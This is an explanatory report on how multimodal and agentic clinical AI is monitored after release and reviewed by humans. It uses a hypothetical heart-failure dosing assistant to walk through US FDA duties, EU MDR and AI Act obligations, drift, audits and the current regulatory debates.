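# Post-deployment monitoring and human review of multimodal and agentic clinical AI

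## Multimodal and agentic clinical AI, and why it is monitored after release

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps to diagnose, treat or follow patients and whose behaviour is learned at least partly from data. The simplest tools perform a single task. A sepsis model uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory values to estimate the risk of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. A chest X-ray model uses an image to estimate the probability of a condition such as a collapsed lung. A hospital can check whether such a tool still works by comparing its scores with which patients were later found to have the condition.

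Newer systems are harder to check. A *multimodal system* draws on more than one kind of input, such as images, free text and tables of laboratory results. A *clinical agent* plans and carries out several steps toward a clinical task, using other software. A product can be either or both. Dinc and Ardic observe in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) that many multimodal tools still combine their inputs once, return an estimate and stop. They contrast this with a hypothetical agent told to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (blood-thinning treatment). It retrieves guidelines, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring schedule. A single-score tool would supply the bleeding risk and leave the rest to the clinician. An agent's run can also last hours or days, according to Dinc and Ardic, and its later steps depend on the results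 of earlier ones.

A *tool call* is a request that an agent makes to other software. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a simulated hospital record for testing agents, with nine tools that read the record and three that write to it. Every call must include a patient identifier. A faulty read gives the agent the wrong evidence, while a faulty write puts a mistaken order or flag in the record.

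Tools make agents more reliable at some tasks. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-made calculators cut the share of wrong answers on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for agents using GPT models. But every calculator or database that an agent relies on can also fail or change.

A reviewer cannot tell from the final answer alone which step went wrong. The reviewer also needs the *trace*, the stored record of one agent run's inputs, tool calls, returned results, outputs and actions. The test environment in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) logs every tool call in replayable form, so a reviewer can check which evidence the agent fetched and whether it supports the final report.

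Most such products are built on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that another company often supplies. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, define foundation models by transfer, the ability to apply what they learned in training to many tasks, including ones their developers did not anticipate, and not by size alone. A medical product's *intended use* is much narrower. It is the purpose, patients and users for which the manufacturer offers the device, and regulators start from it when they judge the product's risk.

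### A hypothetical heart-failure assistant

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. Diuretics make the kidneys remove that fluid. Too small a dose leaves the patient breathless, and too large a dose can injure the kidneys or upset the salts in the blood. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes how clinicians raise the doses of heart-failure drugs in stages over months, checking kidney function, other laboratory values and blood pressure at each step. Rahul Deo, a co-founder of Atman Health, has a product to promote, but he is right to warn there that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department.

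Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for these patients. Everything about it here, numbers included, is an assumption for illustration and describes no real product. The assistant reads a chest X-ray, clinic notes, and tables of laboratory results and medicines, makes about 12 tool calls per case, and drafts a diuretic order. In a typical case it

- confirms the patient's identity, then fetches the latest X-ray and an earlier one for comparison;
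- searches the clinic notes and pulls weights and blood pressures, laboratory results, current medicines and allergies;
- calls a kidney-function calculator, an interaction checker and the hospital's dosing protocol;
- places a draft in the ordering system.

The agent handles 400 cases a week, making about 4,800 tool calls. Eight of those cases (2%) contain a serious error, meaning one that could injure the patient if the order went through unchanged. An example is a higher dose for a patient whose kidney function has dropped since the last visit.

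Eight errors a week is more than 400 a year, and they can occur even if each step rarely fails. If the 12 calls failed independently and any failure made the order wrong, a failure rate of about 1 in 600 per call would produce that many errors. Real failures are rarely so independent. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, warn that an agent's errors can cascade through dependent steps before any person intervenes. For instance, an out-of-date weight would distort the judgement about fluid and then the choice of dose, but the draft order would still look normal.

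### Shadow mode, review before action, review after action

The harm from those eight errors depends on what stands between the draft and the patient. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments on that basis.

In *shadow mode*, also called silent deployment, the system runs on live cases while the hospital hides its outputs from those giving care. The heart-failure assistant would draft its 400 orders out of the clinic's sight, and a study team would compare them with what the clinicians ordered. Its mistakes would not reach patients. Hospitals can use this method to measure how well the software performs on local records, but they cannot learn from it whether care improves once clinicians use the drafts.

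Under *review before action*, often called human-in-the-loop, a person must approve an output before it takes effect. This process also shows which drafts clinicians accept, what they edit, and how long they take. Poursoltan and colleagues caution that light editing may mean either that the drafts are accurate or that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. Psychologists call the second possibility *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to a different decision.

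Under *review after action*, or human-on-the-loop, the system acts first and a person checks some or all of the actions later. Errors need to surface while someone can still correct them, which may be a day or two for a diuretic dose but minutes for a drug already running into a vein. Poursoltan and colleagues also describe an automated arrangement, in which the software does the work at scale and passes people only the cases that meet preset criteria. This is still review after action, in its most automated form, because staff have to resolve the escalated cases and watch for harm. Poursoltan and colleagues add that greater automation is not inherently the goal, and that review before action may be the right permanent arrangement for many uses.

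### What is in use in late 2026

Most of the systems now in hospitals retrieve information, summarise it or draft text, and leave the decision to a person. A well-documented example is Scout, which Duke University's health system built for its own use. Scout searches one patient's record in several steps and answers questions with citations to the source notes and results. Its intended use excludes diagnosis and treatment recommendations. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks with Scout over 11 months.

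Commercial tools go somewhat further. TechTarget reports that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, launched Chart with Art, which drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders, in several outpatient specialties in February 2026. More than 60 organisations use it, according to MarketScale's *Epic is turning its EHR into an AI command center*, which cites Healthcare IT News. At Advocate Health, a hospital group, an agent summarises a patient's history and medicines for the pharmacists who verify medication orders, according to HLTH (2026). The heart-failure assistant, whose draft order awaits a signature, is about as independent as Chart with Art.

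The system that comes closest to acting alone renews prescriptions in Utah. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a chatbot from the company Doctronic confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, verifies the prescription in a national pharmacy database, and either renews it or transfers the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new medicine, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled drugs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a planned progression in which Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is issued and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system involves a clinician only when its own rules require it. Progress has been slow, with doctors still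 reviewing every order in July. Of 2,317 requests from January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter.

In September 2026, ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, announced the teams it is paying to build what would be the first clinical agent for heart failure authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The evidence for these agents is thin. Most of the agents that Xu and colleagues catalogued had no peer-reviewed evaluation. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) likewise found mainly technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with little prospective study in routine care. More trials before release would help, but the agents would still need monitoring afterward.

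### Why testing before release is not enough

Duke tested Scout in a randomised crossover trial in seven specialties from September to December 2025. Scout cut the time for a task by 37.6% with no loss of accuracy beyond a preset margin. Reviewers also checked 187 of its claims by hand and found none fabricated, but that result is statistically compatible with a true fabrication rate as high as about 1.6%.

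Testing after the trial revealed two defects. In April 2026, clinicians trying out a discharge-summary task noticed that the model occasionally misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. The team caught it before the task went into clinical use, and instructed the system to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose. In May, testers found that a subagent (a helper program that fetches evidence) could fail partway through, and Scout might then write an answer without supporting evidence. The check for evidence ran too early to detect this. Yeh and colleagues describe the failure as rare, and trials of ordinary size tend to miss rare failures.

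Suppose that one of the heart-failure assistant's eight weekly errors is always the same kind of fault, which appears in 1 case in 400. A pre-release test on 300 cases has a 47% chance of containing no example of it. In use, the fault appears about once a week.

Open-ended input makes these systems even harder to test. Scout's users typed 46,485 distinct prompts, more than one for every two tasks, and applied them to 37,002 different patient records. No test set can cover that range, whereas a sepsis score takes a fixed list of variables as input.

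Conditions change after a model is tested. *Drift* is a change over time in inputs, outputs or the relation between them that can alter performance. Xu and colleagues describe a sepsis model from Epic whose alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. The rise is worth investigating because the count alone doesn't show whether patients were sicker or a larger share of the alerts were false.

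Many changes can affect the heart-failure assistant, and most are routine. The radiology department buys a new scanner with different contrast. A clinic redesigns its note template and moves the patient's weight to a field that the record search does not cover. New guidelines favour a different drug, or the laboratory starts reporting a result in other units. Sometimes the developer makes the change. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's whole history with Scout and replaced it with a two-year window. In May, 31.7% of tasks had used the whole-history option. After the change, a question about a drug reaction five years ago could well get a different answer.

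Vendors can also update the foundation model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and institutions do not always know when this happens, as Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. They also argue that large language models may not decline in the way conventional models do. A conventional model learns one task from one population and gets worse as patients come to differ from that population. A large language model never had such a population for the clinical task, so one cannot assume the same steady decline. Its performance varies instead with prompt wording, the age of its knowledge and the setting in which people use it. On this view, hospitals need to monitor more than changes in their patients.

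If a model flags patients at high risk and staff then prevent the bad outcome, the model's predictions look wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that its measured accuracy can therefore fall while the service as a whole is doing good. When accuracy falls, someone has to work out whether the model has become worse or staff have prevented the outcomes it predicted.

### Evaluation, audit and monitoring, and who does them

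Evaluation, audit and monitoring are different jobs, though people use the words loosely. An *evaluation* is a study that informs a particular decision, such as whether to release a system or extend it to another clinic. An *audit* is a structured, periodic review of outputs or actions against a *reference standard*, the best available answer, such as pathology or the verdict of an expert panel. *Monitoring* is continuous and relies on signals that are easy to collect. For the heart-failure assistant, the 300-case test before launch is an evaluation. The monthly meeting where two cardiologists judge a sample of draft orders is an audit. The daily count of failed tool calls, missing X-rays and rewritten drafts is monitoring.

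An audit's reliability depends on its reference standard, and a single reviewer's opinion is a weak standard. In a study of quality-measure abstraction that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, nearly half of the disagreements between AI and human reviewers came from human error. The results of Utah's prescription refill pilot also depend on the standard used. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The figure rises to 97% if approval by either the first or second reviewer counts as agreement.

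Manufacturers and hospitals share this work. *Post-market surveillance* is the manufacturer's legal duty to collect and act on experience with a device after sale. *Post-deployment monitoring* is the hospital's continuing checks on a system it uses. The manufacturer knows what it changed in the last update and can pool complaints from every customer, so it may notice a fault that appears once a month at each of fifty hospitals and looks like chance at any one of them. The hospital knows its own templates and scanners and can see what happened to the patient afterwards, so it may notice a fault caused by one clinic's redesigned note, which would not show up in the manufacturer's pooled figures.

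Duke's health system both develops and runs Scout. Scout's logs link each use of a saved task to the response, the citations and any feedback, so the team can find users whom a defect may have affected. A hospital that buys its software has to arrange to share such information with the manufacturer. When a clinician corrects a wrong diuretic dose, the manufacturer learns of the error only if the hospital records the correction and passes it on.

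## Duties under United States rules

A manufacturer's duties after that wrong diuretic dose depend first on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, AI is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). FDA does not usually regulate AI that schedules appointments or prepares bills. Because the test depends on intended purpose, the same language model can be used in one product that is a device and another that is not. Duke's Scout is not intended for any of the listed purposes, but the heart-failure assistant is, because ordering a diuretic is treatment.

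### The exemption for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of the device definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that replaced a 2022 version in January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software has to meet four conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
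- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline;
- it supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them;
- it lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The condition on images comes from the statute, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out, and a product cannot avoid it by explaining its output well on screen. There is also a practical case for the condition. A clinician who doubts a potassium value can look it up, but checking a model's finding of fluid on an X-ray means reading the film again, and many of the people who would use such a tool are not radiologists.

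Independent review is harder to define. Under the statute, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the professional should not "rely primarily" on the recommendation when diagnosing or treating a patient. FDA therefore recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the inputs, the logic, the data behind the method and the validation results, and point out missing or unexpected patient data. Decisions that someone must make within minutes fit the exemption badly because they leave no time for independent review.

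Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. FDA loosened its position somewhat in the revision. It had previously treated software that offered one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as outside the exemption. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

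Because the heart-failure assistant analyses a chest X-ray, that function is a device and the exemption does not cover it. If the supplier removed the image analysis and had the assistant read the radiologist's written report instead, the inputs would be text and tables, which count as medical information. The supplier could argue that a draft order is a recommendation in another form, although an order that takes effect with one click is much closer to an action than written advice is.

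The outcome then depends on whether a clinician can independently review the recommendation. A draft that reads "increase furosemide to 80 mg" with a paragraph of fluent reasoning would probably fail, because the paragraph might not describe how the model reached the dose, and a clinician could not check it without redoing the search. A better draft would show each weight with its date, the latest kidney result beside the previous one, the line of the dosing protocol that applies, and a warning if a search came back empty. A clinician could then work out the dose unaided and compare it with the draft.

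The condition covers only what the software is built to allow, so a supplier can meet it with a well-designed screen even if most reviewers sign without looking. All eight of the assistant's weekly errors could pass through an exempt product, and no federal device rule would require anyone to count them.

Software for patients gets no such exemption. FDA's guidance confirms that its existing policies still apply to device functions that patients or caregivers use.

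### Reporting deaths, injuries and malfunctions

Once software is regulated as a device, its manufacturer has duties after release, which FDA lists in its clearance letters. In a letter to the maker of another product, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, FDA states that the manufacturer must report adverse events under Part 803 of the federal device regulations and run a quality system under Part 820. Part 803 also applies to hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres, but not to physicians' offices. Its reporting deadlines run from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

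| Who reports | What happened | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The device may have caused or contributed to a death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | The device may have caused or contributed to a serious injury | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
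| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 work days |

Hospitals that have filed such reports also send FDA a yearly summary. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage.

Suppose the assistant drafts too high a dose for a patient with failing kidneys, a clinician signs it, and the patient needs dialysis to avoid lasting harm. The hospital has 10 work days, or about two weeks, to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell FDA. If both use all their time, FDA learns of the injury after 44 days. By then the assistant will have handled about 2,500 more cases and made about 50 more serious errors.

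When an order drafted by an AI assistant injures a patient, staff may not suspect the software, because the order carries a clinician's signature and looks like the clinician's mistake. Part 803 covers events to which a device *may* have contributed, including through user error, so the signature is not a reason to leave the event unreported. But staff can connect the assistant with the injury only if they know it drafted the order.

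If the clinician notices the wrong dose and corrects it before anyone is hurt, the hospital has no federal duty to report the error. The manufacturer may well have to report it, because a malfunction that would probably injure someone if it happened again is reportable, but only if the manufacturer learns of it. Part 803 also covers individual events, not error rates. A rise in the assistant's serious errors from 2% to 4% of cases would be alarming, but it would not by itself start any deadline in the table.

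### The quality system, and surveillance that FDA orders

The quality rules fill part of that gap. FDA's Quality Management System Regulation took effect on February 2, 2026, and builds the international standard ISO 13485 into Part 820. Manufacturers must gather feedback from users, investigate complaints, correct the causes of faults, and review and test design changes before putting them into use. These duties cover near misses as well as injuries. If a hospital sends the manufacturer a list of rewritten drafts, the manufacturer's own procedures require it to deal with them.

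Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a design change triggers new verification under this regulation, but the performance of generative AI can drift without any discrete modification. For example, the assistant may get worse when the hospital's laboratory switches units, even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. Complaints might eventually reveal the problem, but the regulation does not plainly require anyone to look for it by rerunning the tests after release.

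Under section 522 of the Act, FDA can order a manufacturer to conduct postmarket surveillance of a moderate- or high-risk device (class II or III) whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months to begin surveillance, which can generally last up to three years. This process suits a durable product such as an implant, but a foundation model could go through several versions before the first patient entered such a study.

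### Changes that FDA authorises in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves every few months. A *predetermined change control plan*, which FDA authorises in advance, lists changes a manufacturer may make without a new submission. FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them in December 2022.

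FDA's guidance on change plans for AI devices calls for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The assistant's plan might allow its supplier to retrain the X-ray component on images from new scanners, provided the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of images, overall and for each type of scanner. The plan could not allow the assistant to start placing orders without a signature, because that would make the assistant a different product.

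Replacing the foundation model falls between those cases. The supplier can say in advance which tests a new version must pass, but not how it will differ, because another company builds it. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA recognises that such changes are hard to specify in advance.

### What the UpDoc clearance covers

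FDA has little precedent for generative AI. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites an UpDoc product that FDA cleared on December 23, 2025 (K253281). UpDoc took the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

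Innolitics describes the cleared function as narrow and supervised by a clinician, with "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", meaning that a language model does the talking and fixed rules govern the clinical part. If this is right, MedTech Dive's statement is too broad, unless it means that no generative model yet makes the clinical decision in a regulated device, or that UpDoc's product is cleared but not yet on sale.

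The heart-failure assistant's design matters more than the dispute over who was first. If its language model only gathers the facts and the hospital's dosing protocol computes the dose, the supplier can test the protocol exhaustively and cite a clearance like UpDoc's as precedent. If the model chooses the dose, that clearance is of little help. Even with a fixed protocol, the model can still supply outdated information, such as last month's weight.

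### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance and places no duties on manufacturers. FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for evidence in future submissions, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The paper is useful because it shows where FDA thinks the present rules fall short.

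#### A grid for risk

FDA would place each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. It may only give information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis measures how severe the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

In the examples Innolitics relays, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, carries high risk, even though both are only information. Without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

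FDA would judge an output by its substance rather than its wording. According to Hall Render, an output can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation that starts as general information can turn into instructions after several exchanges. A tool also fails if it sends too many people to hospital, because unnecessary care has costs and people stop trusting the tool.

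The heart-failure assistant ranks high on the consequences axis, near the insulin example. Its place on the other axis is less clear, because its draft order could count as either advice that directs action or action under supervision. Covington points to larger gaps, noting that FDA does not explain how much evidence it would require for each region of the grid, how the grid relates to existing device classes, or which generative AI functions are devices.

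#### Testing competence, and testing it again

FDA models its approach to evaluation on the training of doctors. Examiners test medical students on a range of abilities, not on every patient they might meet, and supervisors then watch them practise. Similarly, FDA would have manufacturers run a large battery of tests on the finished product and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. Options for confirming the results range from past patient records to shadow mode to a prospective study, which FDA would not require for every device.

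Innolitics lists ten groups of abilities in the battery. One group, for agents, covers planning within safe limits, recognising when a tool returns an error, and stopping for a human check before an irreversible action. To test how the heart-failure assistant handles tool errors, an evaluator might give it an empty laboratory result, or a weight in pounds labelled as kilograms, and check whether it stops or carries on. Another group covers arithmetic, including implausible values and doses adjusted for kidney function.

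The scores would serve as a baseline after release. FDA describes three kinds of monitoring:

- *periodic re-benchmarking*, in which the manufacturer repeats the tests and compares the results with the thresholds set before release;
- *sampled review*, in which independent clinicians judge a selection of real inputs and outputs;
- *drift monitoring*, which looks for signs that performance is getting worse.

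Re-benchmarking and sampled review of live cases catch different faults. Re-benchmarking on a fixed set of cases would show that a new foundation model had become worse at dosing, but it would miss a clinic's moving the patient's weight to another field, since the test cases would still have it in the old one. Sampled review could reveal that change if the sample included the clinic and the reviewers opened the record. FDA also asks whether supervisory agents (separate AI systems that check another system's work) could do some of the monitoring.

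#### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential idea, which FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards.

Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, whereas monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. The firm sells regulatory services to manufacturers and has campaigned for this approach since 2024, but its argument is persuasive. A test of 300 cases had a 47% chance of missing the assistant's fault, which occurs in one case in 400. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 1,200 cases, which the assistant handles in three weeks of ordinary use.

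In those three weeks, however, the fault would appear about three times in the care of real patients, and it would count as evidence only if someone recognised it. Three weeks in shadow mode would supply the same 1,200 cases without exposing anyone to the drafts. The case for the trade is therefore weakest for faults already present at launch and strongest for faults that arrive later with a new model or note template, because testing before launch could not find them.

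Lenz doubts that FDA will follow through. The agency has said in guidance on weighing benefits and risks that data collected after release might settle open questions about effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She adds that the ideas for monitoring may need new legal authority. Without it, FDA could allow a device onto the market based on a promise it has limited power to enforce.

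#### Foundation models and agents

A device manufacturer may know little about the foundation model inside its own product. FDA has suggested a voluntary *foundation model device master file*. The model's developer would give FDA confidential information about training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective.

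FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose. A developer with a large general market may not care much about a few medical customers. A file describes the model as it was on the day of filing, so the commitment to announce updates may be more useful to a hospital than the rest.

Updates from the developer can alter a device without any action by its manufacturer. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is weighing responses that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect, and is asking how manufacturers should detect such changes.

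FDA has no separate framework for agents, but it has asked whether they need extra evaluation because they act in many steps, use outside tools and leave fewer openings for human review. Hall Render notes that agents for documentation, outreach or care coordination may fall outside FDA's authority, while an agent that controls another device or takes a clinically significant action may fall within it. FDA's authority could therefore cover only some parts of a product. For example, the part of the heart-failure assistant that searches the notes might seem administrative, even though a bad search can lead to a dangerous dose.

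### The dispute in the comments

FDA took comments until October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies took part.

The sharpest disagreement is over who is accountable for these devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. FDA had left this open, asking how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies.

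The providers are largely right about evaluation. A clinic cannot inspect a foundation model, and signing a draft order does not make a doctor its designer. Their argument is weaker if it covers all monitoring, because only the hospital can do some of that work. Money is part of the problem. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written for an earlier FDA consultation on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices. It also asked the agency to address the lack of resources at rural and safety-net hospitals, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A monitoring rule that assumes every hospital has a data science team would force those hospitals to break the rule or do without the tools.

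Industry's objections are mostly about the grid. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce endorses the two axes as a way of thinking about risk, but not as a new way of classifying devices. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that if a small difference in description brings a much heavier burden, companies will design products to avoid the stricter category instead of reducing the risk. For example, the assistant's supplier could reword its draft order as a suggestion, change nothing else, and claim a lower place on the grid.

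The Chamber also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It argues that risk depends on how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. FDA worries that patients may be unable to judge an answer themselves. The Chamber's approach would be fair if review reliably caught errors, but otherwise naming a reviewer in the workflow would lower a product's risk rating without making anyone safer.

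The word "competency" is also disputed. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that FDA cited two recent studies that found generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device framework and proposed something closer to medical licensing. The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks within the intended use, because "competency" implies a general ability that the system may not have. The Chamber's position is stronger for an assistant that drafts diuretic orders, since a high score across medicine is weak evidence that the product will detect declining kidney function. Licensing makes more sense for a tool that takes any question a patient types, because nobody can list its tasks in advance.

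The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* likewise calls for oversight based on risk. Almost everyone in the dispute agrees on this, but that agreement settles little until FDA explains what each level of risk would require. FDA says the comments will inform future guidance, which could take a while. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents came years later.

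### The Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

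Its main advantage over the device rules is its broader scope. Hospitals can apply it to a note-drafting tool or an exempt recommendation as well as to a device that FDA has cleared. It also encourages broader reporting than Part 803 requires. Hospitals can confidentially share AI safety events such as the corrected diuretic dose, for instance through a patient safety organisation, even when no death or serious injury has occurred.

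Neither this guidance nor the device rules guarantee that a hospital will be told about a new foundation model before it goes live, so the hospital needs a contract that requires notice. Hall Render advises organisations that depend on outside models to check their contract terms on versions, notice of updates, audit rights and incident response. The hospital with the heart-failure assistant would also want a clause requiring the supplier to accept reports of corrected drafts and say what it did about them.

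## Duties under European Union and United Kingdom rules

In the European Union, the heart-failure assistant's supplier could hardly refuse the hospital's reports of corrected drafts, because the law requires manufacturers to seek such information. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties on logging and human oversight, but most of them will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Great Britain has a post-market surveillance law much like the EU's but no equivalent of the AI Act.

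### The device rules already in force

Article 83 of the MDR requires a manufacturer to actively and systematically gather data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to update its assessment of benefits and risks. The US quality rules do not plainly require a manufacturer to look for drift, but a European manufacturer that only waited for complaints would struggle to show compliance with Article 83.

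The manufacturer must write a surveillance plan (Article 84) stating which data it will collect, which indicators and thresholds it will use, and how it will investigate complaints. The plan is part of the technical file, which a *notified body* examines for all but the lowest-risk devices. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has appointed to certify products.

The manufacturer must also report periodically, on a schedule that depends on the device's risk class. For class I, the lowest, it writes a surveillance report and updates it when necessary (Article 85). For higher classes it writes a periodic safety update report, at least every two years for class IIa and at least every year for classes IIb and III (Article 86). Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could do serious harm. The assistant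 would probably be class IIb, though one could argue for class III because kidney damage from a wrong dose can be permanent. A yearly report would cover about 20,800 of the hospital's cases and, at the assumed error rate, about 416 serious errors. The foundation model might change more than once between reports.

Under Article 87 of the MDR, the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died or their health has seriously and unexpectedly deteriorated, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer would have 10 days to report the case of the patient who needed dialysis, compared with 30 days in the United States. The MDR sets no deadline for the hospital. It only requires member states to encourage health professionals and patients to report, though national law may require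 more.

The MDR's definition of a serious incident suits a device that breaks, such as a pump, better than a model with a known error rate. The definition includes events that *might have led* to death or serious harm, so a wrong dose that a doctor catches before signing could count. On a literal reading, the manufacturer would file eight reports a week. The manufacturer could argue that its documentation discloses a 2% error rate, so one wrong draft is known performance and not a malfunction.

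Trend reporting (Article 88) suits such a model better. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious on their own, if the increase could upset the balance of benefit and risk. It must choose the statistical method and observation period beforehand, in the surveillance plan. If the assistant handled 400 cases a week and its error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, it would make about 16 errors a week instead of 8. At a true rate of 2%, chance alone would produce 16 or more errors in fewer than one week in a hundred, so a single week like that would justify an investigation. However, the manufacturer can count only the errors that hospitals find and report to it.

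### How the AI Act fits on top of the device rules

The AI Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is the *provider* (here, the manufacturer), and the organisation that uses it is the *deployer* (here, the hospital). An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device.

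*MDCG 2025-6* is the main guide to the overlap between the AI Act and EU medical device rules. It is a legally non-binding set of questions and answers from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) and the board of national representatives that advises on the AI Act. According to its table, all devices in class IIa and above are high-risk if they contain AI, while most class I devices are not.

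Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption are not high-risk either. A European hospital that built the heart-failure assistant itself, as Duke built Scout, could avoid the high-risk duties for a product that makes the same errors. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, even though it requires, among other conditions, that no equivalent product on the market would meet the patients' needs as well.

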